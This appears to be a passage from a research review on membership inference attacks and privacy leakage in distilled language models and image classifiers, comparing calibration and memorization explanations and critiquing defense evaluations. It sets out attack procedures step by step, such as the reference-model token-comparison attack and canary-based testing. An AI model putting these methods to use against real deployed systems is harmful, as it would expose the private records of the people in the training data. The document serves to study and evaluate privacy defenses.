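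Sentence pairs with high memorization scores, which the teacher could reproduce only by training on them, were not especially likely to reappear in the students' outputs, perhaps because a small student lacks the capacity to learn them. Distillation can therefore increase extractive memorization without passing the rarest translations on to the student.

### Students that never train on the private records

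To isolate what passes through the teacher, *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* split 11,000 instructions and responses into separate sets for the teacher and the student. The teachers were GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA-2 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The study used six distillation methods and seven membership inference attacks. Some attacks used only the student's loss, and others compared it with a reference model's loss.

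The best attack had an AUC of 0.98 against the OPT teacher. Against the largest OPT student, with 1.3 billion parameters, its AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.83 depending on the distillation method. Distillation weakened the attacks, as the data-processing inequality allows, but did not stop them.

The other results suggest a smaller danger to individuals than these averages do. At a false-positive rate of 1%, where guessing would identify 1% of the private records, the attacks identified an average of about 1.6% from the GPT-2 students and 1.8% from the OPT students. The strongest attacks identified more. Hard distillation was the most vulnerable method at low false-positive rates, probably because the teacher's outputs contained private text.

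The choice of loss also affected how easy students were to attack. Distillation losses usually penalize a student most for giving a low probability to an output that the teacher gives a high probability. Students were harder to attack when trained with a reversed loss, which penalizes them most for giving a high probability to an output that the teacher gives a low one. Training on text that the student had generated made students easier to attack. As the share of such text rose from none to all, the AUC on the OPT student rose from 0.76 to 0.83.

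The study also reports that students memorize 11.35% of the same samples as the teacher. This figure is the share of samples on which the student and teacher reproduced the same number of the next 32 tokens. It doesn't measure recitation, because a sample would count even if both models got only three tokens right. The researchers also didn't compare this student with one that had a different teacher, so some of the matches may have nothing to do with the private data.

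Membership inference and extraction gave different rankings of task risk. Membership inference had an AUC close to 0.90 for creative writing, brainstorming and general questions, but below 0.60 for classification and for questions whose answer is in an accompanying passage. Extraction worked best on those last two tasks. One likely reason is that their prompts nearly determine the answers, so a student can produce the right text without having memorized it. This counts as successful extraction but gives little evidence of whether the text was in the training data.

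Cui and colleagues compared 12 pairs of released models, including BERT, GPT-2, Llama and Gemma models and their smaller counterparts. They found no consistent difference between teachers and students. The attack did worse against the teacher in seven of the ten statistically significant differences, and they conclude that teachers protect their training data better.

Cui and colleagues' method can't support that conclusion. They chose each attack's threshold at random, requiring that it put at least 20% of the records in each category. The loss attack was right about 49.9% of records against the teacher, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and 51.8% against the 3-billion-parameter student. Every record that it got right only against the student was a member, and every record that it got right only against the teacher was a non-member. This shows only that the attack labeled more records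 as members when it ran against the student, not that the student is weaker, as Cui and colleagues concluded. The true-positive rate rose by about 33 percentage points and the false-positive rate by about 29, so almost all of the change came from the placement of the threshold.

They also treat lower attack accuracy as better protection, even when it is far below 50%. The loss attack was right about BERT's records only 10.3% of the time, so an attacker who reversed its answers would be right 89.7% of the time. The members came from books and the non-members from a set of web instructions released years later, so the attack was probably detecting the type of text.

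### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token at each point in that answer, and the student trains to match those probabilities. The answers change as the student improves. Some developers also give the teacher information that the student doesn't receive, such as a reference solution. In a medical version, a student might answer from a case description alone while the teacher also receives a doctor's confidential notes.

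The student never trains to produce the reference answer, so its loss on that answer is a poor sign of membership. On a mathematics model, Lu and colleagues found that a loss attack had an AUC of 0.516. Averaging the loss over the model's own answers did no better, at 0.502. Their attack looks for the few tokens that training on a particular record made more likely:

1. Train eight reference models with the same distillation procedure on similar data that excludes the candidate record.
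2. Give the target model the problem and the reference answer, and have it write eight new answers.
3. For each token in those answers, compute the logarithm of the probability that the target gives it, without the reference answer as input. Subtract the highest value that any of the eight reference models gives it.
4. Keep positive differences as they are, multiply negative ones by 0.04, and average them all. A high average suggests membership.

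If the target gives a token a probability of 0.60 and the highest reference gives it 0.40, the difference in log probability is about +0.41. If the target gives 0.50 and the highest reference 0.55, it is about −0.10, which the weighting shrinks to −0.004. The comparison uses the highest reference value because training on similar problems raises many of the same probabilities. In the mathematics experiment, only 7% of tokens had a positive difference, and an ordinary average obscured them. The small weight on negative differences corrects for records on which the models disagree widely, where the target will sometimes give higher probabilities by chance.

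Lu and colleagues tested their attack on 15 models, covering mathematics, medical questions and programming. Its mean AUC was 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the strongest existing attack on each model. Most of the improvement came from examining new answers. When the existing attacks ran on the same answers, the strongest reached 0.826. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the new attack identified between 21% and 74% of the training records, depending on the model.

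A version of the attack that needs only the model's output text, not its probabilities, had an AUC of 0.66 to 0.85. It made about 4,000 to 8,000 queries for each record, so a service could hinder it by limiting queries. Both versions require the attacker to train reference models with the target's own training recipe. The training sets were also small enough for the models to process each record several times. The study did not attack an ordinarily fine-tuned model trained on the same records, so it doesn't show whether on-policy distillation leaks more than ordinary fine-tuning.

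*Policy Alignment* (2026) uses another signal, how far distillation moved the student toward the teacher on a given prompt. The test needs the student's full probabilities from before and after distillation, the teacher or a close substitute, and some records whose membership is already known, according to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026). It is therefore more useful to an auditor working with the developer than to an outsider.

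Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent the leakage. The table shows the results for one student. The change in task score is in percentage points, relative to the model before distillation.

| Training method | Mathematics: score, AUC | Medical questions: score, AUC | Programming: score, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | +5.00, 0.916 | +3.98, 0.967 | +0.57, 0.847 |
| LoRA | +2.50, 0.646 | +2.46, 0.787 | +0.14, 0.659 |
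| LoRA with differential privacy | +1.67, 0.490 | +0.04, 0.504 | +0.07, 0.510 |

Differentially private training reduced the attack to chance, but it also removed almost all of the benefit of distillation in two of the three subjects, and a model that has barely learned from its training records reveals little about them. The mathematics test had only 30 questions with eight attempts each, so a gain of 1.67 points is four more correct answers out of 240.

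As with PATE's student on house numbers, the privacy budget of about 8 was too large for the formal guarantee to rule out much leakage, so the evidence for protection is that this attack failed.

*DP-OPD* (2026) gives the same kind of guarantee for on-policy distillation by clipping the student's updates and adding noise to them. Its accounting treats the teacher as fixed, so querying the teacher during training uses no privacy budget. This is correct for the student's private dataset if the teacher did not train on it. If it did, the noise in the student's updates doesn't protect what the teacher had already memorized.

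### Does a higher temperature help?

Borkar and colleagues found that raising the distillation temperature reduced memorization. They note that this differs from the 2023 result of Jagielski and colleagues, in which a lower temperature made membership inference harder. Both results can be correct, because the two experiments placed the private data differently and used attacks that measured different things.

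In the 2023 experiment on temperature, the student never trained on the private records, so anything it revealed about them came from the soft labels. When the temperature is low, those labels contain little beyond the teacher's top answer.

In the 2026 experiment, the student trained on the private texts themselves, so the soft labels were not its only source of information about them. The labels determined how strongly training pushed the student toward each exact token. A higher temperature weakens that push, as in the example where it lowers a probability from 0.99 to 0.24.

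The attacks also differ in that a single wrong token can defeat extraction while membership inference still works, as with the goldfish loss. Raising the temperature could therefore make a student less likely to recite a text but make it easier to tell that the text was in the training data. Neither paper ran the other's attack at different temperatures, so this remains a hypothesis. A test that finds less recitation at a high temperature doesn't show whether membership inference is harder, or whether the student reveals records that only the teacher trained on.

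## Is overconfidence or memorization the better explanation?

The overfitting account wrongly predicts how several regularizers affect leakage, so researchers have looked for a better explanation. Some link leakage to calibration, but they disagree about whether overconfidence makes training records easier or harder to identify. Others link leakage to memorization, which is how much a model's answer on a record depends on having trained on that record.

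### Overconfidence on training records

Researchers usually measure calibration error on unseen data, grouping the answers by confidence:

calibration error = Σ (n_g / N) · |accuracy_g − confidence_g|,

where n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.95, of which 80% are right, and 40 answers with an average confidence of 0.60, of which 55% are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. Training records play no part in this calculation.

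Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks*, use a different measure, which applies to one record at a time. Let p* be the true probability of the record's label given its input. If half of all photographs as blurry as this one show a cat, and the label is "cat", then p* is 0.5. The relative calibration error is

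Δ = (average confidence in the label, over models trained on the record − p*) / p*.

If models trained on the blurry photograph give "cat" an average confidence of 0.6, Δ is 0.2.

Their theory makes four assumptions about how a model's outputs on the record vary from one training set to another:

- The list of probabilities follows a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of positive numbers that add up to 1.
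- Models that did not train on the record give its label the correct probability p* on average.
- One number, s, sets how closely the outputs cluster around their average, and it is the same for models that trained on the record and models that did not.
- Every wrong class gets the same average probability.

The attacker's advantage at any false-positive rate is then at most the square root of D(out‖in) + D(in‖out). Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and "in" and "out" are the distributions of outputs with and without the record in the training set. For an attacker who sees only the probability of the true label, the bound works out to

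advantage ≤ √( s·d·[ψ(s(p* + d)) − ψ(s·p*) + ψ(s(1 − p*)) − ψ(s(1 − p* − d))] ).

Here d = Δ·p* is how much training on the record raises the average confidence in its label, and ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. The bound rises with Δ, so a model that is more overconfident on its training records may leak more. The bound is higher for an attacker who sees all the probabilities, and the difference grows with the number of classes.

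In the paper's main example, p* is 0.5, Δ is 0.2 and s is 4. The bound on an attack's advantage is then 0.46, but the best possible attack on these two distributions has an advantage of only about 0.18. Part of the difference arises because the proof uses a weak version of Pinsker's inequality; the standard version would halve the bound to 0.23.

The theory assumes that models that did not train on the record are right on average, so Δ measures exactly how much training on the record raises confidence in its label. The main result is therefore that an attack works better when training on a record changes the output more. This is close to the definition of leakage, so the result is less surprising than it looks.

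The theory also predicts that smaller training sets reduce leakage, because models trained on less data vary more, which makes the target's outputs harder for an attacker to guess. This holds only if Δ stays fixed. In practice, a network trained on few images usually becomes much more confident on them than on other images, and the badly overfitted networks in earlier experiments were easy to attack.

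Zhu and colleagues tested the bounds on simulated outputs that follow their assumptions. They also checked the Dirichlet assumption against two image classifiers and found a close fit. For that check they combined many images of one class, but the theory concerns a single record across many training sets. They did not train networks with different levels of calibration and then attack them.

### Overconfidence on everything else

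Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting argue in *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks* that overconfidence protects training records. Neural networks often give confident answers on images they were not trained on, including images that belong to none of their classes. An attacker who treats high confidence as a sign of membership will therefore mistake many non-members for members.

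They prove an extreme version of this for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Multiplying almost any input by a large enough constant pushes the network's top probability toward 1, so the attack labels the input a member. Real images have limited pixel values, so a service could reject the inputs the theorem describes.

Their experiments show the same problem with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, an attack that labels an image a member when the model's highest predicted probability exceeds a threshold identified 92% of members but also mislabeled 45% of non-members. Attacks also labeled as members more than a third of the images in STL-10, a different dataset with similar content.

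They then trained a network on Stanford Dogs, a set of photographs sorted by breed, and compared several ways of changing its confidence. The Laplace approximation replaces the last layer's weights with a range of plausible values after training, which makes the model less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant, here 10, after training. The last two columns give the AUC of an attack that uses the highest probability and of one that uses the top three.

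| Model | Accuracy on unseen images | Calibration error | AUC, highest probability | AUC, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.7% | 25.1% | 78.1% | 78.3% |
| Label smoothing | 64.7% | 5.8% | 85.6% | 86.2% |
| Laplace approximation | 59.6% | 5.6% | 78.2% | 78.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 59.7% | 51.0% | 69.8% | 79.6% |
| L2 penalty | 48.2% | 11.9% | 61.8% | 61.9% |

Label smoothing greatly improved calibration and made both attacks stronger. The attack that uses the model's highest predicted probability identified about 82% of members, compared with 84% before, but it wrongly flagged only 24% of non-members, down from 39%. This matches the prediction of Hintersdorf and colleagues, because fewer unseen images had the extreme confidence that causes false alarms.

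The paper's table contradicts the general trade-off between calibration and privacy that the paper infers from these results. The Laplace approximation improved calibration as much as label smoothing did and left the attacks unchanged. The L2 penalty halved the calibration error and weakened the attacks, though it also lowered accuracy by 11 points. Only label smoothing improved calibration while increasing leakage, and it also changes how the network represents images and how it spreads probability over the wrong classes.

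### Do the two papers conflict?

Zhu and colleagues vary a model's confidence on its training records. Hintersdorf and colleagues are concerned with its confidence on everything else. Suppose three models have the same accuracy on unseen records:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence on training records | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Average confidence on unseen records | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
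| Accuracy on unseen records | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Overconfidence on unseen records | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference between the two confidences | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.02 |

Replacing model A with model B removes the overconfidence on unseen records and makes the training records easier to identify, as Hintersdorf and colleagues argue. Replacing model C with model B raises confidence on the training records and also makes them easier to identify, as Zhu and colleagues argue. Both changes widen the gap between confidence on training records and confidence on unseen records. Models B and C are equally well calibrated on unseen data, but B reveals far more about its training data.

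The papers also assume different attacks. Hintersdorf and colleagues apply one rule to all records, so any unseen image with very high confidence becomes a false positive. Overconfidence on unseen records is weaker protection against a likelihood-ratio attack, which accounts for images that every model classifies confidently. Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest that there may be no meaningful membership inference attack, but the likelihood-ratio attack's success at very low false-positive rates shows that this underestimates attackers.

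### Calibration that an attacker can undo

Temperature scaling shows why calibration alone can't determine how much a model leaks. Dividing every logit by the same positive constant T changes the model's confidence but not which class ranks first, so accuracy stays the same. For example, logits of 4, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.936 at T = 1. At T = 10, the three probabilities are 0.415, 0.307 and 0.278.

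Anyone who sees all the probabilities and knows the temperature T can reverse temperature scaling, as with a teacher's soft labels. Here ln(0.415/0.278) is about 0.40, and multiplying by 10 recovers the original difference of 4 between the first and last logits. Repeating this for every class recovers the original probabilities. The best attack on the full outputs therefore succeeds exactly as often at T = 10 as at T = 1, although the calibration error may be very different.

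This also limits Zhu and colleagues' theory. Reversible transformations of the outputs, such as temperature scaling, change Δ but not the Kullback–Leibler divergences in their general bound. If their Dirichlet assumption holds before temperature scaling, it generally fails afterward, so their formula can't be right for both versions of the model.

The Stanford Dogs experiment fits this argument. Dividing the logits by 10 made the model far too unsure of its answers, which doubled its calibration error. The attack on the highest probability became much weaker, but the attack on the top three probabilities became slightly stronger. The second attack used a small neural network trained on the outputs of a shadow model with the same temperature scaling, so it could adapt to the flatter probabilities.

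A single threshold on the highest probability does worse because the temperature changes how records rank. For example, if two images have logits of (6, 0, 0) and (10, 5, 0), their highest probabilities at T = 1 are 0.995 and 0.993, so the first image looks more like a member. At T = 10 they are 0.477 and 0.507, and the order reverses. The full outputs contain the same information at both temperatures, but a threshold on the highest probability uses a different part of it at each.

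Calibration still matters when the attacker sees less of the model's output. An attacker who gets only one probability can't reverse the temperature scaling, and rounding the outputs can erase the small differences that remain at a high temperature. But if a service returns only the top answer, temperature has no effect on what it reveals.

### A memorization score for each record

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines memorization by comparing what happens with and without one record. For record i, with input x_i and label y_i, in a training set S, the score is

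mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(x_i) = y_i when h is trained on S] − Pr[h(x_i) = y_i when h is trained on S without record i].

A is the training procedure and h is the model it produces. The probabilities reflect the randomness in training, such as the order of the records. If 98 of 100 models trained with a photograph in their data label it correctly, and 31 of 100 models trained without it do, the photograph's score is about 0.67.

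This score is also the membership advantage, on that record, of a crude rule that calls a record a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. The formula's first term is the rule's true-positive rate on the record, and the second is its false-positive rate.

The score is therefore a lower bound on how much the record leaks, because an attacker can always use this rule. The record may leak more than its score, because a better attack may use the model's confidence. Suppose the rescaled confidence φ of the likelihood-ratio attack averages 9 for models trained on a record and 5 for models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. These averages correspond to probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.993. Both groups of models almost always classify the record correctly, so its memorization score is about 0. But an attacker who sets a threshold of φ = 7 has a true-positive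 rate of 97.7% and a false-positive rate of 2.3%, for an advantage of about 0.95.

Feldman also proves that the average memorization score, over all records and random training sets, equals the expected generalization gap in accuracy, apart from a negligible one-record difference in training set size. (The printed lemma has the sign reversed.) This is the per-record version of the result by Yeom and colleagues. A gap of 13 points could mean that every record scores 0.13, or that 13% of records score 1 and the rest score 0. In the second case, the simple rule exposes 13% of people completely.

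The lemma implies that any regularizer that narrows the accuracy gap must lower the average memorization score. If leakage still rises, the cause must be a change in which records the model memorizes, or something the score doesn't measure, such as confidence.

Computing the score exactly would require retraining many models for every record. *SoK* (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023) describes an estimate that needs only hundreds or a few thousand training runs, because it leaves out many records at once and reuses each model for all of them. Likelihood-ratio attacks train their shadow models in almost the same way. *SoK* also rejects the older practice of defining memorization as the generalization gap, because the gap is an average that can't identify individual records and because memorizing some records improves performance on unseen data.

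### Why accurate models memorize rare records

Feldman explains that improvement by noting that classes contain many small subgroups. Photographs of birds, for example, cover many species, settings and angles, and a training set may include only one photograph of some combinations. A model that can't infer that photograph's label from the rest of the data has to memorize it, which helps it label similar photographs later.

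A single example doesn't show how common its subgroup is. One unusual patient record may represent a condition that several future patients will have, or it may be a one-off. Memorizing the one-off doesn't help, but a model that memorized no single examples would also lose the benefit of the useful ones, so the most accurate strategy is to memorize both.

Feldman gives a numerical example with 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 training records, where the i-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the records are the only ones from their subgroup. A learning method that doesn't fit those records has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible method, which is about 15% with ten equally common classes.

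This supports part of the overfitting account. A strong penalty makes it harder to fit a label that the other records don't predict, so it should lower both memorization and accuracy, as the strongest penalties did in the experiments above. But it also means that a regularizer can raise accuracy by helping a model learn from rare examples. Kim and colleagues found evidence of this in the unusual but clear photographs that sharpness-aware minimization memorized more than ordinary training did.

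The theory concerns labels and average accuracy under an assumed distribution of subgroups, and doesn't predict how much a particular regularizer will change leakage. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) call for methods that separate rare but valid records from noise, because suppressing both can harm the people the rare records describe. Feldman's argument suggests why separating them will be hard when a subgroup has only one example.

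### Attacks that miss the most memorized records

If memorization causes leakage, a good attack should find highly memorized records most easily. Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, using memorization scores that an earlier study estimated from 4,000 models. They trained 128 networks, ran seven attacks on ten of them, and grouped the images by memorization score.

Attacks that used one confidence threshold for all records did worst on the most memorized images, because these images are usually hard to classify. Even after training on a strange photograph, a network may be less confident about it than about an ordinary one that wasn't in its training data. Raising the threshold to avoid false positives therefore excludes the strange photographs first.

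The table compares five of the attacks. Difficulty calibration corrects the target model's answer by subtracting the average answer of shadow models that did not train on the record.

| Attack | Accuracy on a balanced pool | Members identified at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 75.6% | 0.08% |
| Loss | 75.5% | 0.14% |
| Classifier trained on shadow models | 76.5% | 0.32% |
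| Difficulty calibration | 76.4% | 19.09% |
| Likelihood ratio | 80.3% | 25.71% |

Difficulty calibration is no more accurate on average than the classifier trained on shadow models, but it identifies about 60 times as many members at the low false-positive rate. Comparing the target model with models trained without a given record reveals memorized records that a single threshold for all records misses.

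Li and colleagues also compared memorization scores across training methods. DisturbLabel, whose wrong labels had weakened the likelihood-ratio attack, also lowered the scores of many atypical images. Random changes in color, which had barely affected the attack, left the scores nearly unchanged. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, raised the scores and roughly doubled the share of CIFAR-100 images that the attack identified (from 34% to 69% with one common method). It also widened the generalization gap, so either memorization or overfitting could explain this result.

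The memorization scores and the likelihood-ratio attack agree partly because both compare models trained with and without a record. Their agreement is good evidence that the older attacks target the wrong records, but weaker evidence that memorization causes all leakage.

The weak correlation that Li and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 between the generalization gap and the likelihood-ratio attack's success is also hard to interpret, because the eight recipes in their main comparison had gaps between 6.7 and 7.4 points, too similar to predict much. In the much larger comparison by Rahmani and colleagues, the gap was a useful predictor. Large reductions in the gap therefore probably do reduce leakage, while small ones don't reliably indicate less leakage.

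### Which records stay exposed

Khalil and colleagues examined which training images a well-regularized model still exposes. They took their most accurate CIFAR-10 model, trained with an L2 penalty and 25% dropout, and selected the training images that a loss attack identified at a 1% false-positive rate. In a plot of the network's internal representations, these images lay mostly at the edges of their class clusters.

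Many of these images were unusual for their class, including a cat behind a red net, a tiny bird in a blue sky and a man on a horse. A tool that highlights the pixels behind a decision marked the net rather than the cat, and the people on a truck rather than the truck. The network seems to have learned accidental details of these photographs, like the pink background in the one of Tony Blair.

The method of selecting images weakens this evidence. Loss attacks are poor at finding individual members, and Li and colleagues found that these attacks tend to miss the most memorized ones. Some of the selected images may also have been false positives that happened to have a low loss. However, the likelihood-ratio attack leads to a similar conclusion about outliers, including in the onion-effect experiment described below.

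Khalil and colleagues propose a defense that mixes an image's logits with the average logits of its predicted class, with more mixing for images far from the center of the class. The defense cut the loss or entropy attacker's advantage from 15.4% to 7.7% without lowering accuracy. Like temperature scaling, it changes the model's outputs but not the model itself, so attacks designed for it might recover some of the hidden signal.

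They also suggest retraining without the exposed records, which protects those records perfectly. They leave the question of whether this creates new risks for other records to future work, but an earlier experiment had already answered it.

### The onion effect

Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, removed the most exposed images from CIFAR-10 and measured what happened to the rest. Their experiment had three steps:

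1. Train 200,000 small models on random halves of the 50,000 training images, and use the likelihood-ratio attack to measure how often an attacker is right about each image.
2. Remove the 5,000 images on which the attack does best. Most of these are atypical, and some have wrong labels.
3. Train new models on the remaining 45,000 images and repeat the attack.

At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the original attack identified 1.5% of members. It identified only 0.1% of the 45,000 images that were harder to attack, so removing the other 5,000 should have cut the attack's success about 15-fold. After retraining without those 5,000, however, the attack identified 0.6% of the remaining images, only a 2.5-fold reduction, because removing the outliers exposed images that had been safe.

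Carlini and colleagues ruled out measurement noise, the smaller training set, and near-duplicate images as explanations for the effect. Per-image measurements from two independent sets of 100,000 models agreed almost perfectly. Removing 5,000 random images barely changed the attack's success, and removing near-duplicates beforehand did not change the effect.

Another experiment tested whether the outliers had been using up the network's capacity to memorize. If so, filling that capacity with new outliers should protect the other images again. Adding 5,000 CIFAR-100 images with random labels left the remaining CIFAR-10 images as exposed as before.

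Their explanation is that an image is an outlier only relative to the other images in the training set. They chose the ten images whose exposure had risen most and identified which other images had protected each one. Removing all 5,000 outliers had raised the attacker's average advantage on these ten from 0.42 to 0.80. Removing 25 images chosen for each of the ten raised it by 0.22, more than half as much. The same procedure raised the advantage on ten random images by 0.08, so the effect is concentrated on a second layer of unusual images. For ten images that had seemed safe, it raised the average advantage from 0.02 to 0.14.

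The onion effect fits Feldman's definition, in which a record's memorization depends on the whole training set S and the training procedure. A list of exposed records is therefore valid only for that training set and procedure. A defense aimed at the currently exposed records may leave others exposed later.

### What each account predicts

Memorization better explains which records leak. It explains why outliers are exposed and why attacks that apply one threshold to every record fail. Calibration helps explain why those attacks succeed or fail, but a model's calibration can change without changing how much its full outputs leak.

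Neither overconfidence nor memorization reliably predicts whether a regularizer will raise or lower leakage. It is most useful to compare a model's full output on a record when it has trained on that record and when it hasn't, including its confidence, the probabilities of the wrong classes, and the spread of the outputs. This comparison comes closest to measuring leakage itself, so it often predicts little until someone has trained and tested the models.

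The table compares the explanations and splits calibration by the records it is measured on. The ridge column covers the L2 penalty in general, and the distillation column covers the records that only the teacher trained on.

| Account | Label smoothing | Ridge | Sharpness-aware minimization | Distillation | Where the account fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Observed** | Often more leakage, but less to the likelihood-ratio attack on CIFAR-10 | Usually less, but more to some attackers without the label | More on all four datasets tested | Less on average, with little protection for some records | |
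| **Overfitting** | Less when the gap narrows | Less | Less when the gap narrows | Less | Label smoothing and sharpness-aware minimization can improve accuracy and increase leakage |
| **Calibration on training records** | Less, because it caps confidence | Less, if it lowers confidence on training records | Unclear without measuring confidence | Less if the student is less confident on the teacher's records | Ignores confidence on unseen records, and temperature scaling can change it without changing what the full outputs reveal |
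| **Calibration on unseen records** | More, because unseen records get less extreme confidence | More if calibration improves | More, because unseen records cause fewer false alarms | Depends on the student's calibration | The Laplace approximation improved calibration without adding leakage, and an L2 penalty improved calibration and reduced leakage |
| **Memorization** | Lower average score when the gap narrows | Less, because fitting unusual labels costs more | More for rare but useful records, despite a lower average score when the gap narrows | Less, except for records the teacher memorized and passes on | The score is only a floor and misses leakage through confidence and the wrong classes |
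| **Output shape** | More to attackers who see every probability | More when outputs shrink by a larger factor on unseen records | More when outputs on unseen records vary less | More when soft labels contain more detail about the teacher | Even probabilities for the wrong classes can't explain why the likelihood-ratio attack improved on CIFAR-100, and soft labels led to less recitation than hard distillation in language models |

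## How can a test make a regularized model look more private than it is?

None of these explanations predicts leakage well enough to replace testing, but tests can mislead too. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) describes three mistakes that make a defense look better than it is. Researchers run an attack that the defense happens to block, average the result over all records, or compare the defense with a poorly tuned version of differentially private training. When Aerni and colleagues adapted the attacks to five defenses and aimed them at the most exposed records, the attacks' true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate rose from under 7% to between 28% and 74%.

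### A signal that the attack doesn't read

An attack that reads a model's loss will fail if a regularizer evens out the loss, even if training records still stand out in some other way. Kaya and colleagues looked for such remaining differences with a metric they call distance-to-confident. It measures how far an input must move before the model becomes confident about it:

1. Take the model's median loss on its training set. Any input with a lower loss counts as being in a confident region.
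2. For a record outside these regions, change each pixel by a tiny amount in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. Repeat up to 100 times, and stop when the loss falls below the median.
4. Record the largest change to any pixel, multiplied by 1,000.

If the model treats training and unseen records alike, their average distances should match. The gap is the difference between the two averages divided by the average for unseen records. The table shows results on CIFAR-100, with each regularizer at the most protective setting that lowered accuracy by less than 15%.

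| Training | Loss attack's advantage | Distance, training records | Distance, unseen records | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularizer | 68.9% | 1.1 | 8.0 | 86.2% |
| Label smoothing | 43.8% | 1.9 | 13.3 | 85.7% |
| Distillation | 21.6% | 2.4 | 6.7 | 64.2% |
| Random cropping | 9.0% | 4.2 | 5.2 | 19.2% |

Distillation cut the loss attack's advantage by more than two thirds and left the learned attack no better than guessing, but the gap remained large. Label smoothing also weakened the loss attack while leaving the gap almost unchanged. Cropping weakened the loss attack and shrank the gap, so its protection looks more genuine.

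Kaya and colleagues also measured the gap under differential privacy, but only on Fashion-MNIST. With privacy budgets between about 2 and 200, the loss attack had an advantage of only about 1%, but the gap stayed large until the budget fell below about 2. A developer relying on the loss attack would have stopped adding noise too early.

The metric needs the model's parameters, and Kaya and colleagues did not turn it into an attack. The metric also compares averages, so a few unseen images with very long distances could produce a large gap even if the distances for most images overlap. A large gap is therefore a reason to look for a better attack, but it doesn't measure how many records that attack would identify.

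Aerni and colleagues built stronger attacks on two defenses. One of them, HAMP, trains on softened labels, then replaces the model's confidences with random ones that keep the classes in the same order. The likelihood-ratio attack, which relies on confidence, identified only 2.1% of CIFAR-10 training images at a 0.1% false-positive rate. The adapted attack uses only whether the model correctly classifies each of 18 shifted and flipped copies of an image. Choquette-Choo and colleagues used the same kind of information to attack augmented models. The adapted attack identified almost three times as many images as the likelihood-ratio attack.

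The other defense was self-supervised learning, which first trains a network without labels to give altered copies of an image similar representations, then trains a small classifier on top. Most of the memorization happens in the first stage, but the classifier's confidence mainly reflects the second. The adapted attack compares the network's representations of two altered copies and treats high similarity as a sign of membership. Against a version called MoCo, it raised the true-positive rate from 2.0% to 23.6%. This attack requires access to the network's internal representations, and with only the final outputs, the rate was 3.6%.

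### Averages that hide the most exposed records

The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate measures privacy better than average accuracy does, but researchers usually calculate it over a whole dataset, so it is still an average over people. Aerni and colleagues show this with a fake defense called "name and shame", which outputs 1 if one particular person's record was in the training data and 0 otherwise. That person has no privacy, yet over a dataset of 50,000 records, no attack on this output can have a true-positive rate more than 0.002 percentage points above its false-positive rate. Adding more people to the dataset makes the measured leakage even smaller, although that person is still fully exposed.

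Ordinary models show a milder form of this. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 CIFAR-10 models, each trained on a random half of the data, to calculate a separate true-positive rate for each image. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the attack identified about 4% of members over the whole dataset, but its true-positive rate for the most exposed image was 99.9%. The most exposed images were mislabeled (people labeled "truck"), ambiguous (a bird on a car) or unusual (a boat on land).

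Nobody can train 20,000 models for every defense. A cheaper method uses canaries, which are records planted in the training data to stand in for the most exposed ones:

1. Choose 500 training images and alter them to resemble the records that the defense protects worst. The default is to give each one a random wrong label.
2. Train 64 models with the defense. Every model trains on the other 49,500 images, and each canary goes into the training data of half the models.
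3. Attack each model in turn, using the other 63 as shadow models.
4. Calculate the true-positive rate on the canaries alone.

This produces 32,000 guesses, 16,000 of them about canaries that the model did not train on, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to 16 false positives. One model with 500 canaries would provide only about 250 such guesses, too few to measure a rate that low.

Mislabeled canaries work well because a model can learn their labels only by memorizing them. On undefended models, the attack did about as well on these canaries as on the single most exposed natural image. On the 500 most exposed natural images, its rate was only 63%, because exposure falls quickly down the ranking. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) uses the same design, with 500 mislabeled canaries and 64 models.

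Canaries also have to suit the defense. Self-supervised models ignore labels for most of their training and reproduced the wrong label on only 1.3% of mislabeled canaries, so Aerni and colleagues planted unrelated ImageNet photographs instead. For SELENA, which labels each training record using only sub-models that never trained on it, mislabeled canaries gave a rate of 13.8%. The rate rose to 52.7% when a correctly labeled copy of each canary could also be in the training data. The wrong label reaches the student through the copy, as in the example of two patients with similar records.

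Tang and colleagues expected such pairs to be rare in practice, but Aerni and colleagues found similar ones in CIFAR-10, including an image of a bird that closely resembles another bird image labeled "airplane".

The next table compares the true-positive rates of the usual test and the new one at a 0.1% false-positive rate. The usual test runs the likelihood-ratio attack on ordinary images, and the new one runs the best adapted attack on canaries.

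| Training | Accuracy on unseen images | Usual test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100.0% |
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
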